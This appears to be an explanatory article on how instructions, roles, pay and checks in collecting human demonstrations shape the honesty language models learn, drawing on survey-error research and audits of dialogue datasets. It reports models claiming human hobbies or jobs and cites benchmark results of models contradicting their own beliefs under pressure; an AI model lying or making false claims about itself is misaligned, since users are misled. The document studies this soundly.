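# How data collection protocols shape the honesty that language models learn from human demonstrations

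## What it means for a model to learn honesty from human examples

A large language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to each word that might come next in a text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that have gone through several rounds of training. In the first round, called pretraining, developers adjust the model's internal numbers, or parameters, so that it better predicts each next word in an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. A pretrained model can continue almost any text, but it has no settled way of answering a question, because on the internet a question may be followed by a good answer, a joke or another question. Developers therefore pay people to write the kind of answers they want and train the model further to imitate those answers. The conditions under which people write them, from the wording of the instructions to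 the pay, can affect how the model later makes claims, expresses doubt and talks about itself.

A demonstration is a prompt together with an answer that a person wrote for it. The person is the writer, the answer is the reference answer, and the protocol is everything that governs how writers work.

### How a model learns from demonstrations

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early assistant. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and assembled demonstrations for some 13,000 prompts. In the first step, supervised fine-tuning, it trained GPT-3, a pretrained model, with sixteen passes through these demonstrations. In the second, contractors ranked the fine-tuned model's own answers, and a separate model learned to predict the rankings. In the third, OpenAI trained the fine-tuned model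 towards answers with high predicted scores.

During supervised fine-tuning the program works through each reference answer word by word (strictly, by words and pieces of words). At every position it has the prompt and the answer so far, and it gives some probability to the word that the writer put next. Training pushes down a quantity called the loss, which adds up the negative logarithms of those probabilities:

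loss = −log p(w₁ | prompt) − log p(w₂ | prompt, w₁) − … − log p(wₙ | prompt, w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Here w₁ to wₙ are the words of the reference answer, and the bar means "given". A word the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and a word it gave 0.01 adds 4.6. After each batch of examples, an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the total loss, so the model gives the writer's words a higher probability next time.

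The training loss depends only on the writer's words and the probabilities the model gives them, so reproducing a false sentence lowers the loss just as reproducing a true one does. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) gave this as a reason for going beyond imitation. They observed that the loss doesn't distinguish inventing a fact from choosing a poor synonym, and that it pushes the model to give probability to every demonstration, including bad ones.

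A data collection protocol can change how often a model guesses by changing how often the writers do. Suppose a hundred writers answer the same question, and seventy guess while thirty write that they don't know. If p is the model's probability of guessing, the average loss on that choice is −0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p). This is lowest at p = 0.7, when the model guesses seven times in ten, whether or not it has the answer. An instruction or payment rule that reduced the number of guessers from seventy to forty would move the minimum to p = 0.4. Real datasets rarely hold a hundred answers to one question, and this calculation ignores how models generalise across questions.

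### Truthfulness, honesty, faithfulness and admitting ignorance

Truthfulness means saying only what is true, while honesty means saying only what matches the speaker's own beliefs and degree of confidence. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) express the core of each as a conditional in *Truthful AI*: if a truthful system states S, then S is true; if an honest system states S, then it believes S. An honest system with false beliefs will therefore state falsehoods. A system that never speaks satisfies both conditions, as they point out, so a developer also has to ask for useful answers.

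A statement is faithful when a supplied source, such as an article the model must summarise, supports it. *FAITHDIAL* (Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2022) defines this strictly. Some part of the source must entail the statement, meaning that if the source is true, the statement must be true too. A claim can fail this test and still be correct, and *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) allows that adding such correct claims might even improve a summary.

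Saying "I don't know" can be honest or dishonest, like any other answer. Suppose a user gives a model a passage that misprints the year the Eiffel Tower opened as 1887, then asks for the year. The correct year is 1889. The model always answers 1889 when asked without the passage, and it still believes this after reading the passage.

| Answer | Truthful? | Honest? | Faithful to the passage? |
|---|---|---|---|
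| "1889" | Yes | Yes | No |
| "1887" | No | No | Yes |
| "I don't know" | No, since the model does know | No | Makes no claim about the tower |

A model that wrongly believed the year was 1890 would be honest if it answered "1890", though it would be neither truthful nor faithful. If a model had no idea what year it was, the honest answer would be "I don't know."

Honesty is hard to measure because it depends on what a model believes. Ouyang and colleagues saw no way to read a model's beliefs, so they measured truthfulness instead. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) ask a model about a fact several times in neutral terms and treat a consistent answer as its belief. They then put the model in a situation that gives it a reason to say something else, such as drafting a press statement for a client. They count contradicting the belief as a lie and record evasion separately.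 Among the leading models of early 2025, all since superseded, none openly stuck to its belief in more than 46% of cases, and lying rates in the published ranking ranged from 27% to 63%.

Honest expressions of doubt are even harder to learn from human examples, because a hedge copied from writers who were unsure doesn't show how reliable the model's own answer is. *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback?* (2024) points out that a model can be "certain" that its reply should contain the words "I'm not sure" simply because those words are the likely continuation. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) had the same worry about imitation in general in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. They wanted an AI to be right 80% of the time when it claimed 80% confidence, and didn't think it was enough for the AI to copy a "seemingly humble and honest expert".

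### The worker who loved to surf

*Wizard of Wikipedia* (Dinan, Roller and colleagues, 2018) presents 22,311 conversations between paid online workers, collected to teach models to talk knowledgeably. In each conversation, one worker, the apprentice, played a curious learner. The other, the wizard, could see Wikipedia passages that the apprentice could not, and was asked to convey their contents in a fun and engaging way. A model was meant to take the wizard's role later, so the wizard's lines serve as reference answers.

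Dziri and colleagues reprint one conversation in which the apprentice would love to learn to surf but is terrified of sharks, and asks, "Do you surf?" The passage on the wizard's screen describes a surfer as someone who rides the forward or deep face of a moving wave. The wizard replies, "I absolutely love to surf", and adds that riding on the forward face of a wave is exhilarating. A turn later, the wizard mentions "a little hidden cove near me".

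The transcript doesn't show whether this worker really surfs. If the worker does, the reply is truthful, honest and friendly, but only partly faithful, since the passage covers waves and not the wizard's hobbies. Fine-tuning a model on this reply lowers the loss by making "I absolutely love to surf" a more likely answer to "Do you surf?" The worker made no mistake, but "I" now refers to the model, and the sentence is false of a program without a body. It is also dishonest by Ren and colleagues' test if the same model's answer to a neutral question is that it has never been in the sea.

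Dziri and colleagues had other workers rewrite the reply. In the new version, the speaker says it is "impossible for me to surf" because it is a virtual bot, then turns to what the passage does cover. This answer is true of the model but false of the person who typed it. *Honesty and Its Limits* (Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward, 2026) ties honesty to the role in which someone speaks, so on its account that person was not lying. It uses an example from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, in which a creationist teaches evolution. She does not believe what she says, but she is honest as a teacher because her pupils rely on her for what the evidence supports and her private views play no part in the lesson. Someone writing lines for a model is in much the same position. A demonstration can therefore be honest when a person writes it but dishonest when a model imitates it, or false of the writer but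 suitable for the model to copy, so hiring honest people is not enough to ensure that a model learns honesty from what they write.

A model trained on human replies can learn to make claims that were true of the writer but are false of the model, such as saying that it surfs. In *Robots-Dont-Cry*, Gros, Li and Yu (2022) showed raters about a hundred replies written by people playing the part of a chatbot and asked whether a machine could truthfully say them. For about 14% of the replies, most raters said no. Claims about abilities carry the same risk as claims about hobbies. Askell and colleagues give the example of a model implying that it can book a flight, which many human writers could do. Statements that don't use the word "I" can also be a problem, because an expert may know the date they write, while a model that repeats the pattern may be guessing.

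Early systems did pick up such claims. One of Dinan and colleagues' models, which replied by choosing a line from the training conversations, produced "I love toga parties!" and then a description of its toga and sandals. When a user asked a model that Dziri and colleagues trained on the same data in 2022 whether it had considered becoming a paramedic, it replied "I'm a nurse". Those systems are now obsolete, and two transcripts don't show how often this happened. Developers have since made honesty an explicit aim of training, as Anthropic does in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). But Ren and colleagues found that models still contradicted their own beliefs under pressure at a time when such aims were already common.

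### Honesty norms and the parts of a protocol

If a model learns anything general about honesty from its demonstrations, it learns an honesty norm, which is a regularity in when it asserts, hedges, declines or describes itself. The term does not imply that the model has a conscience. Anyone can measure the norm by asking the model questions and recording how often it responds in each of these ways. Suppose two models would each get half of a set of questions wrong if they answered them all. The first declines 60% of the questions it would get wrong and 5% of those it would get right, while the second declines 30% of each. They decline about equally often, but only the first model's "I don't know" helps the user predict whether its answer would have been wrong.

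The right regularity for a model to learn depends on what the model is supposed to be. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues argue that nobody has settled this, since people use the same assistant as a friend, a doctor and a research tool, and each role has its own rules about what to volunteer and what to withhold. They suggest tying honesty training to an explicit description of the role. A data-collection protocol already contains such a description, whether or not its designers intended it. For example, Dinan and colleagues told their wizards that they had just met the other person and were eager to talk, a situation in which people talk about themselves.

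Six parts of a protocol could plausibly shift a model's honesty norm. The right-hand column below gives possible mechanisms, which need evidence.

| Part | Example | How it could shift the norm |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness first when collecting training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in final evaluations | Writers who put helpfulness first may answer where they would otherwise admit doubt |
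| Roles | A stranger making conversation in Dinan and colleagues' data, a bot in that of Dziri and colleagues | The role decides whose life and abilities "I" refers to |
| Information shown | Wizards see Wikipedia passages and apprentices do not | Apprentices ask things that the passages do not cover, and wizards fill the gap from memory or imagination |
| Answer options | A wizard who finds no relevant sentence can click "no sentence used" | The click frees the wizard from the source without telling the apprentice so |
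| Pay | A flat fee per answer | A quick guess earns as much as a checked fact |
| Checks | Dziri and colleagues set a 20-question entry test and had a student review workers' output daily | Writers drop the faults that cost them work and may keep the rest |

Wizards clicked "no sentence used" on only 6.2% of their turns, but their other replies didn't necessarily keep to the chosen sentence. A wizard could select a line about waves and then write about a cove.

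### What the evidence has to show

The causal question is whether changing one part of a protocol, with everything else held fixed, would make the trained model assert, hedge, decline or describe itself differently, and whether more of what it says would be true. Answering it requires showing how the protocol affects the reference answers and how those answers affect the model. An audit that counts unfaithful reference answers shows neither effect, even if it finds them in most of a dataset, because it measures only the answers themselves.

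Auditors can find many faults in a set of demonstrations that have little or no effect on the model. The model may already have had the same fault before fine-tuning. Ouyang and colleagues (2022) found that GPT-3 made up information in 41% of tasks that required it to rely on a given text, before any training on the contractors' work, and in 21% after all three training steps. Both models are now obsolete, but any study of bad demonstrations still needs to measure the model before fine-tuning. Later training on rankings may also mask or strengthen what the demonstrations taught. The model may learn a habit narrowly, for example by inventing hobbies only in small talk. Auditors who test for faithfulness will also count true sentences as faults if they are missing from the source, and a model could copy these without becoming less truthful.

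If experts wrote only accurate answers for a dataset, every answer would pass a fact-check, but a model trained on them might still learn to answer confidently when it lacks the relevant knowledge.

Some evidence suggests that training after pretraining affects honesty. Across 27 models, Ren and colleagues found that accuracy tended to rise with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty tended to fall (−0.60). They infer that differences in honesty come largely from design decisions and fine-tuning. However, this is a correlation across companies that differ in many ways, and it doesn't separate the effect of demonstrations from the effects of the ranking and reward stages that follow them.

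In a cleaner test, researchers would randomly assign writers to two protocols that differ in only one part, and have both groups answer the same prompts. They would then train two copies of the same pretrained model, one on each group's answers, with the two sets equal in number and similar in length. Finally, they would ask both copies and the original model the same new questions. Rewriting an existing dataset and retraining on it is much cheaper, but it tests only how the answers affect the model, not how the protocol affects the answers.

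## What survey research knows about errors made in collecting answers

Survey researchers have spent decades testing how the method of collecting answers changes them. They split a sample at random, give each half a different wording or kind of interviewer, and compare the results. These experiments bear on how a protocol affects what people write, but they can't show what a language model then learns from it.

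### Total survey error

A survey uses a sample of people to estimate something about a population, such as the share of adults without health insurance. Total survey error is the gap between that estimate and the true figure, whatever caused it. *The total survey error framework*, a chapter of *Bit by Bit*, an introduction to social research, divides this error into representation errors and measurement errors. *Position* (Eckman, Plank and Kreuter, 2024), which argues that AI developers should learn from survey methods, gives the example of a health insurance survey handed out in doctors' waiting rooms. Too many insured people would answer it, which is a representation error. If some respondents thought the question included car insurance, their wrong answers would be a measurement error.

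Measurement errors have four main sources: the instrument (the questionnaire, with its wording, layout and answer options), the interviewer, the respondent and the mode (the channel, such as a phone call or a web form). Interviewers may reword questions or hint at answers, and respondents may misremember, hurry or hide something. Instrument error affects everyone who fills in the questionnaire, while an interviewer's habits affect only the people they interview.

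Statisticians separate errors that repeat from errors that vary. Imagine running the same survey many times, with new respondents and interviewers each time. The bias is the difference between the average of all those estimates and the true value. The variance is the average squared distance of the estimates from their own average. Together they make up the mean squared error, which is the average squared distance from the truth:

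mean squared error = bias² + variance

This works because each estimate's distance from the truth is its distance from the average estimate plus the bias. Squaring that sum also produces a cross term, but it averages to zero because the estimates' distances above and below their average cancel.

In *Total survey error* (2010), Robert Groves and Lars Lyberg acknowledge that most surveys never estimate all these components, because the designs needed are too burdensome. They see the framework's lasting value in planning, where it helps researchers balance costs against different errors. A developer collecting demonstrations could similarly spend the same money on more writers, more answers from each writer or more time to test the instructions, and these reduce different errors.

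### Forty writers and 12,000 answers

Answers that one interviewer collects tend to resemble each other. The intraclass correlation, written ρ (rho), measures this as the share of the total variance in answers that lies between interviewers. It is 0 if interviewers make no difference and 1 if everyone who meets the same interviewer gives the same answer. The statistician Leslie Kish used it to calculate the design effect:

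design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of interviews per interviewer. The design effect is the factor by which clustering answers by interviewer multiplies the variance of an average, compared with the same number of independent answers. The second term arises because each answer has a correlation of ρ with each of the m − 1 others collected by the same interviewer. Schnell and Kreuter (2005), in *Separating Interviewer and Sampling-Point Effects*, divide the number of answers by the design effect to find how many independent answers would be equally precise.

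The same calculation works for writer effects, the variation in answers that depends on who wrote them. For example, a developer might hire forty writers and give each 300 random questions to estimate how often they admit that they don't know. If ρ is 0.02, the design effect is 1 + 299 × 0.02 = 6.98, so the 12,000 answers estimate that rate about as precisely as 1,720 independent ones would.

If the writers admit ignorance in 20% of answers overall, even a correlation of 0.02 between answers from the same writer means that their individual rates typically lie about six percentage points from that average, so one writer might be at 14% and another at 26%. Collecting more answers from the same forty writers hardly helps, because the equivalent number of independent answers can't exceed 40 ÷ 0.02, or 2,000, however many they write.

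Hiring more writers reduces writer effects, but it doesn't reduce a bias that all the writers share. Suppose the writers don't know the answer to 20% of the questions. The instructions tell them always to be helpful, so they guess at some of these and admit ignorance in only 12% of their answers. The table compares changing the instructions with ways of spending more money on the project. The standard error is the square root of the variance, and the last column is the square root of the mean squared error, both in percentage points.

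| Design | Design effect | Equivalent independent answers | Standard error | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 writers, 300 answers each, "always be helpful" | 6.98 | 1,720 | 0.78 | 8.04 |
| 40 writers, 3,000 answers each, same instructions | 60.98 | 1,970 | 0.73 | 8.03 |
| 400 writers, 30 answers each, same instructions | 1.58 | 7,590 | 0.37 | 8.01 |
| 40 writers, 300 answers each, instructions that welcome "I don't know" | 6.98 | 1,720 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

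Using ten times as many writers halves the standard error but barely changes the total error. The last row assumes that the new instructions remove the bias completely, which real instructions probably wouldn't.

### How much interviewers matter

The value of 0.02 is realistic for interviewers. *The Past, Present, and Future of Research on Interviewer Effects* (Olson, Smyth and colleagues, 2020) reports correlations from 0.001 to 0.20 and above, with medians typically below 0.02. By its calculation, a correlation of 0.02 with 50 interviews per interviewer almost doubles the variance and increases standard errors by 40%. Writers often have much larger workloads. For InstructGPT, OpenAI had roughly 40 contractors and 13,000 prompts, an average of about 325 prompts each. The correlation could also be higher for writers, because they choose every word, while interviewers only influence what someone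 else says.

Kish's 1962 results show how much the correlation depends on the question. In one study with 20 interviewers, correlations ranged from 0 to 0.07 across 46 variables. In the 1950 US census, they were at most 0.005 for age and sex but reached 0.05 for difficult items, which Schnell and Kreuter describe as those that required respondents to search their memories or do calculations.

Each interviewer usually works in one neighbourhood, and neighbours resemble each other, so when their answers are similar, researchers can't easily tell how much of the similarity the interviewer caused. Schnell and Kreuter separated the effects of interviewer and area with a survey on fear of crime in 160 small areas across Germany. Two survey institutes each sent a different interviewer to every area, and the researchers divided the addresses between them at random. Across 118 questions, interviewers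 accounted for an average of 77% of the variance that interviewers and areas caused together. Even the distance that people reported to the nearest train station varied more with the interviewer than with the area. Schnell and Kreuter suggest that people faced with an unfamiliar question look to the interviewer for help in working out a reasonable answer.

A developer who wants to measure writer effects needs the same kind of random assignment. If one writer answers medical questions and another answers questions about films, a difference in how often they admit ignorance may come from the topics. Letting writers skip prompts would bring the problem back. *How Much of Interviewer Variance Is Really Nonresponse Error Variance?* raises a similar concern about surveys: interviewers may seem to get different answers partly because different people agree to talk to them. *Explaining Interviewer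 Effects*, a 2017 synthesis by Brady West and Annelies Blom, covers interviewers' influence on recruitment, answers and data processing.

Even with random assignment, forty writers may be too few to measure ρ well. *Measuring and Explaining Interviewer Effects in Centralized Telephone Surveys* analyzed nine surveys and found that estimates based on the usual 30 to 40 interviewers were unstable. It got reliable figures only by combining results across questions and surveys.

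It isn't clear whether open questions, which demonstrations resemble most, are especially prone to interviewer effects. Stefkovics and Ligeti, in *What types of survey questions are prone to interviewer effects?*, compared 31,270 correlations from ten waves of the European Social Survey in 28 countries and found that attitude questions, other non-factual questions and questions late in the interview were especially prone. The nine telephone surveys showed little difference between factual and attitude questions, or between open and closed ones. Schnell and Kreuter cite studies on both sides. Some of these disagreements may come from differences in training and workload that the original studies didn't report.

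### Shortcuts, "don't know" and made-up answers

Eckman and colleagues describe four steps in answering a survey question: understanding it, searching memory for relevant information, combining that information into an answer, and fitting the answer to the available options. Writers go through much the same steps and can introduce an unsupported claim at any of them. Suppose a writer must answer "When did the library open?" from an article about a town library. The only date the article gives is 1998, when the library reopened after repairs. The writer might read "open" as "reopen", overlook a line saying that nobody knows the founding date, or infer a date from a remark about the architecture. The writer might also have doubts but leave them out because the guidelines ask for short, confident answers.

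Answering survey questions carefully takes effort. In 1991 the psychologist Jon Krosnick described how respondents reduce that effort by satisficing, which means giving an acceptable answer when the best one would take more work. Eckman and colleagues cite eye-tracking studies showing that people don't read every option when a question tells them to select all that apply. They also report that such shortcuts become more common as surveys get longer, and that respondents tend not to read instructions or click on definitions, especially when they think they already understand the concept.

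Writers may think they already know what "helpful" and "truthful" mean, so a developer can't count on them to open a link to its own definitions. Eckman and colleagues noticed that three questions on the screen where OpenAI's contractors rated answers put extra information behind rollovers or links. They recommend putting definitions in the question itself. Fatigue could be a bigger problem in data work than in surveys, because data workers often repeat a similar task for as long as they choose, while a survey ends when the questions run out.

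Survey researchers have argued for years about whether to offer a "don't know" option, which Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser studied at length. Some say it gives people an easy way to avoid thinking. Others say that having no opinion is a valid response and that forcing people to choose makes the data worse. A survey can also use a filter, an initial question about whether the respondent has an opinion at all, which makes it easier to say no.

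Both views could be right about different people, and the difference matters for demonstrations. A writer who admits to not knowing an answer sets a good example, but if a writer clicks "don't know" to avoid reading a page, the model may learn to decline questions that it could answer from the text it is given. A developer could tell these cases apart by including some questions whose answers are plainly on the writer's screen. Writers who often choose "don't know" on those questions are using it as a shortcut. Early trials with labelers, which Eckman and colleagues summarise, found little sign of this. Writers also face incentives that survey respondents don't. If they expect a reviewer to reject "I don't know", guessing becomes the easier way to avoid the reading.

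Some respondents go further and give answers they know are false. When a "yes" brings up a set of follow-up questions, they can learn to say "no" to keep the survey short. Researchers including Frauke Kreuter (2011) and Stephanie Eckman (2014) have studied this behaviour, known as motivated misreporting. A questionnaire can reduce it by asking all the yes/no questions before any follow-ups, so that respondents don't yet know that a "yes" leads to more questions.

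A developer could cause the same problem while trying to improve quality. If the writing screen requires a paragraph of explanation for "I don't know" but for no other answer, writers may work out after a few paragraphs that guessing is quicker. If it instead required a source for every factual claim, some might write vaguely to avoid making any. Experiments would be needed to show whether writers do either, but a developer can look for the incentive before hiring anyone.

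Interviewers sometimes invent whole interviews. Olson and colleagues describe a study that used interview length and answer patterns to look for falsifiers, then compared the results with fieldwork that had identified three. The statistical signs helped in some respects and failed in others, and three cases are too few to give a useful detection rate. A survey organisation can also phone the supposed respondents, but a demonstration has no respondent to phone because the writer is the only person involved. A reviewer can check an invented date against a source, but has no practical way to check whether a worker really loves surfing.

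People also rely on the information in a question when they answer it. Eckman and colleagues report that respondents who see their answer from a previous survey tend to say it still applies. When a question lists only common examples, respondents tend to leave out less common things. Writers who edit a model's draft may therefore leave some of its mistakes in place, and guidelines full of confident sample answers may discourage writers from admitting ignorance, even if the rules allow it.

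### Reading a script or explaining the question

Survey organisations usually try to make interviewers interchangeable. In standardised interviewing, as Olson and colleagues describe it, interviewers ask questions exactly as written, record what the respondent says and follow up inadequate answers without steering them. The aim is to limit interviewers' effects on the answers, but the same words may still mean different things to different people.

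Conrad's *Conversational Interviewing* summarises an experiment on this problem that he and Michael Schober published in 1997. The questions came from three big government surveys, and professional interviewers asked them by telephone. The researchers knew the right answers because they had people answer from made-up descriptions instead of from their own lives. Some interviewers kept to the script, while others could explain what a question meant. Accuracy was almost perfect under both methods when it was clear how the question applied to the description. When it was less clear, allowing explanations increased accuracy by almost 60%, but it also made interviews much longer.

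In a 2000 study, Conrad and Schober tested the effect of letting interviewers explain survey questions to a national telephone sample. Everyone first answered ten factual questions about their housing and recent purchases in a scripted interview. In a second interview with the same questions, half had a scripted interviewer again and half had one who could explain the questions. The second group changed their answers more often, and their reasons fitted the official definitions better. In later laboratory work, people interpreted even "household furniture" and "living in a house" differently from what the survey designers intended. They understood the questions most accurately when interviewers offered an explanation whenever they suspected confusion, without waiting to be asked.

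In *Can Conversational Interviewing Improve Survey Response Quality without Increasing Interviewer Effects?*, West, Conrad and colleagues (2018) tested whether giving interviewers this freedom increases ρ, since each interviewer could explain things differently. In their national face-to-face survey, conversational interviewing reduced bias and seldom raised ρ much. Any slight increases did not outweigh the reduction in bias.

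Writers face similar confusion over how a rule applies. "Write only true statements" is easy to apply to the date of a battle, but much harder to apply to "I love to surf" when the writer really does. Restating the rule more strictly wouldn't settle this. A supervisor who answers questions could, though that would take some time. However, the survey interviewers had official definitions to explain. If a developer hasn't decided whether "I" means the writer or the model, supervisors will pass on their own views, and each supervisor's group of writers may learn a different rule.

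### What carries over to demonstrations

Eckman and colleagues apply survey findings to labels, a term they use for nearly every kind of human input to AI training. Most of their examples involve choosing between options, so extending the findings to written answers, as in the table below, is partly an inference.

| Source of error in a survey | Counterpart in collecting demonstrations | Possible error | Possible remedy |
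|---|---|---|---|
| Instrument | Instructions, screen and answer options | All writers guess because nothing tells them that they may express doubt | Test several versions before the main collection |
| Interviewer | A dialogue partner, or a supervisor who explains the rules | A partner's personal questions draw out invented hobbies | Pair people at random and agree on explanations |
| Respondent | The writer | The writer answers from memory to avoid checking a source | Pay for checking time and hire more writers |
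| Mode | A form, a live chat or a voice recording | A waiting partner leaves no time to look anything up | Let writers pause and revise |

The writer appears in the respondent's row because the writer has to find the answer. But a writer also produces hundreds of records, as an interviewer does, so the design effect applies. *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, 2026) lists annotator effects as the counterpart of interviewer effects.

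Testing the instrument is the remedy most clearly linked to shared bias. According to Eckman and colleagues, survey teams may spend weeks or months drafting questions, using cognitive interviews to find out how people understand them, and then launching with a small group to look at response times and "don't know" rates. A developer could ask a few writers what they think each rule means and what they would do if they couldn't find an answer.

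Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, turn the comparison into a statistical model. In its basic form, a label depends on four things:

label = true label + difficulty of the item + labeler's tendency + momentary noise

The model adds the terms on an underlying scale and converts the sum into the probability of a correct label. An ambiguous sentence can mislead every labeler. A labeler without medical training may repeatedly mislabel medical claims, while a tired one may mislabel a claim one day and label it correctly the next.

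Chew and colleagues analyzed a dataset in which four labelers judged whether one sentence follows from another, for 500 pairs of sentences. Strict tests of faithfulness require the same judgment about a source and a claim. The labelers also explained their choices and, two months later, judged the pooled labels and explanations without knowing who had written them. When Chew and colleagues treated the consensus as the truth, the odds of an error were about nine times higher for ambiguous pairs. But they had identified ambiguous pairs partly from the labelers' responses, so their method produced some of that relationship.

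Treating the consensus as the truth also hides instrument error. If the guidelines had led all four labelers to accept loose paraphrases, their shared mistake would have been counted as the correct answer. The model has no separate term for the instrument, and Chew and colleagues list instructions among the things they left out. They also note that two labelers may agree because they learned from the same guidelines. High agreement among writers is therefore weak evidence that a protocol is sound. To detect instrument error, a developer needs an outside standard or a second group working under different instructions.

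The results also suggest that a quality check can itself introduce error. The judges had about a 90% chance of approving a typical label. Chew and colleagues estimate that a judge one standard deviation stricter than average would approve about 76% of typical labels, while a judge one standard deviation more lenient would approve about 97%. Approval depended much less on who had produced the label. Four judges are too few to show how reviewers differ in general, but if writers' pay depends on approval, a single reviewer's preferences could shape many answers.

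### Where the comparison breaks down

The survey formulas work for answers such as "three hours", whose distance from the true number can be measured. They can't be applied directly to a paragraph, because two doctors can answer a question differently without either saying anything false, and a single answer can contain nine true sentences and one false one. A researcher first has to choose a feature of the answers to count, such as false claims, hedges or admissions of ignorance. Each feature has its own bias and design effect. For example, an instruction to remove hedges could leave the number of false claims unchanged while making them all sound more certain.

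Chew and colleagues have a second version of their model for tasks without one true answer. It assumes each labeler has their own true answer and counts a label as an error only if that labeler later rejects it. The difference between the versions is roughly that between truthfulness and honesty, since the first compares labels with a shared standard and the second with what the labeler thinks. The choice of version changed the results a great deal. Under the second, labelers differed widely in how often they made errors (a standard deviation of 1.19 on the model's scale), while pairs of sentences hardly differed (0.05). Ambiguous pairs had lower odds of error, at 0.68 times those of other pairs, because labelers tended to stand by readings that others rejected.

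Neither standard would count the wizard's claim to love surfing as an error. A worker who really surfs would still make the same claim two months later, and a fact-checker who knew the worker would agree.

Dialogues raise a different problem, because the partner does part of an interviewer's job by asking questions and reacting to the replies. A writer with no good answer may look to the partner for clues, as Schnell and Kreuter's respondents seem to have done with interviewers. A partner who asks "Do you surf?" after saying how much they want to learn is plainly hoping for a yes. Partners also affect what the writer has to answer, because they make up their own questions, while interviewers start from a shared questionnaire. Conrad and Schober's interviewers explained questions to get accurate answers, whereas the apprentices in *Wizard of Wikipedia* were there to have an interesting chat,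 so the benefits of conversational interviewing may not carry over to dialogue partners.

Partners also add a second source of clustering. If people pair up at random and rarely meet twice, the design effect is approximately

1 + (m₁ − 1)ρ₁ + (m₂ − 1)ρ₂

where the first pair of symbols refers to writers and the second to partners. Suppose that in the forty-writer example each partner also takes part in 300 answers, and that partners account for 1% of the variance. The design effect rises from 6.98 to 9.97. In practice it would probably be higher still, because several answers often come from the same conversation.

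Surveys and machine learning differ most in what people do with the answers. Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter contrast surveys, which estimate a figure for a population, with machine learning, which learns a rule that gives an output for each input. Errors that cancel out in an average don't cancel out in such a rule. If half the writers say that the Eiffel Tower opened in 1888 and half say 1890, the average is the correct year, 1889, but a model that imitates them learns to give each wrong year half the time.

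Two datasets with the same average can also teach different habits. Suppose one writer admits ignorance in 5% of answers and another in 35%, and each writes half of the dataset, so the overall rate is 20%. If both answer a random mix of questions, a model has little reason to treat one topic differently from another. If the first writer answers all the medical questions and the second answers all the history questions, the model can learn to be confident about medicine and cautious about history, even though the overall rate is still 20%. Survey researchers have found a similar problem with interviewers. Loosveldt, Wuyts and Beullens (2018), in *Interviewer variance and its effects on estimates*, found that interviewers influence the correlations between attitude questions, so their effects aren't limited to averages.

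The design effect therefore doesn't measure how much a model can learn. In the example, 12,000 answers are equivalent to 1,720 independent ones for estimating how often writers admit ignorance, but they may still contain 12,000 different facts. A dataset also doesn't need to include rare cases in their true proportions. Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter note that surveys sample rare groups in proportion, while machine learning oversamples them. If only 2% of the 12,000 questions had no known answer, each of the forty writers would see about six of them. A developer who wanted the model to learn when to admit ignorance would have good reason to add more.

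An error that every writer makes should also be easier for a model to learn than one writer's quirk. In the simplest case, the model reproduces the proportions in its training data, so a habit of one writer in forty appears in at most 2.5% of its answers, while a habit that all forty pick up from the instructions could appear in every answer.

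## Audits of human-written reference answers

Researchers can audit a dataset to find errors that many writers share. They draw a sample of its reference answers, have labelers compare each one with its source, and count the answers that go beyond their sources. Researchers have audited conversations, news summaries and short biographies this way, and have looked less systematically at descriptions of photographs. In several widely used datasets, more than half of the answers contained something the source didn't support, though much of it may have been true.

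### Three sets of conversations

*On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models* (Dziri, Milton and colleagues, 2022) audited three datasets in which paid workers chatted in pairs, with reading material on screen. Wizard of Wikipedia and CMU-DoG both use text from Wikipedia, but CMU-DoG is only about films. Topical-Chat covers many subjects and uses facts from Reddit, Wikipedia and news articles.

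Two students with a background in linguistics judged 200 randomly chosen replies from each dataset. They put each reply into one of five categories, considering only what followed from the source. The examples below come from Wizard of Wikipedia.

| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | Everything in the reply follows from the source | The source describes dragons as creatures in the myths of many cultures, and the reply repeats this |
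| Fully unsupported | The content doesn't follow from the source | The source is about stories that change history, and the writer names a favourite Harry Potter film |
| Partly unsupported | Some of the content follows and some doesn't | The writer agrees with the partner's complaint about romance, then gives the source's definition of love |
| Generic | The reply conveys no factual information | "Are you a fan of hard rock?" |
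| Uncooperative | The reply follows from the source but ignores the partner | The partner can't find a job and asks what the writer does, and the writer recites a definition of marketing |

The labelers also recorded the function of each reply, such as asking a question, giving objective information or disclosing the speaker's opinions, feelings or experiences.

| | Wizard of Wikipedia | CMU-DoG | Topical-Chat |
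|---|---|---|---|
| Fully unsupported | 19.7% | 61.4% | 46.8% |
| Partly unsupported | 42.3% | 5.1% | 17.1% |
| **Unsupported in total** | **62.0%** | **66.5%** | **63.9%** |
| Supported | 24.1% | 16.2% | 22.9% |
| Uncooperative | 8.5% | 4.1% | 0.5% |
| Generic (the remainder) | 5.4% | 13.2% | 12.7% |
| Disclosures, as a share of unsupported replies | 50.9% | 56.2% | 61.5% |

The models that Dziri and colleagues trained on these replies went beyond the source even more often, with one exception.

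The two students rarely disagreed. Fleiss' kappa measures how far labelers agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the five categories, kappa was 0.89 in Wizard of Wikipedia, 0.85 in CMU-DoG and 0.83 in Topical-Chat. Two people who assigned the Wizard of Wikipedia categories at random, in the proportions shown above, would agree on about 29% of replies. A kappa of 0.89 therefore means that the students agreed on about 92%. The students had trained together with the researchers, so their agreement shows only that they applied the same rule in the same way.

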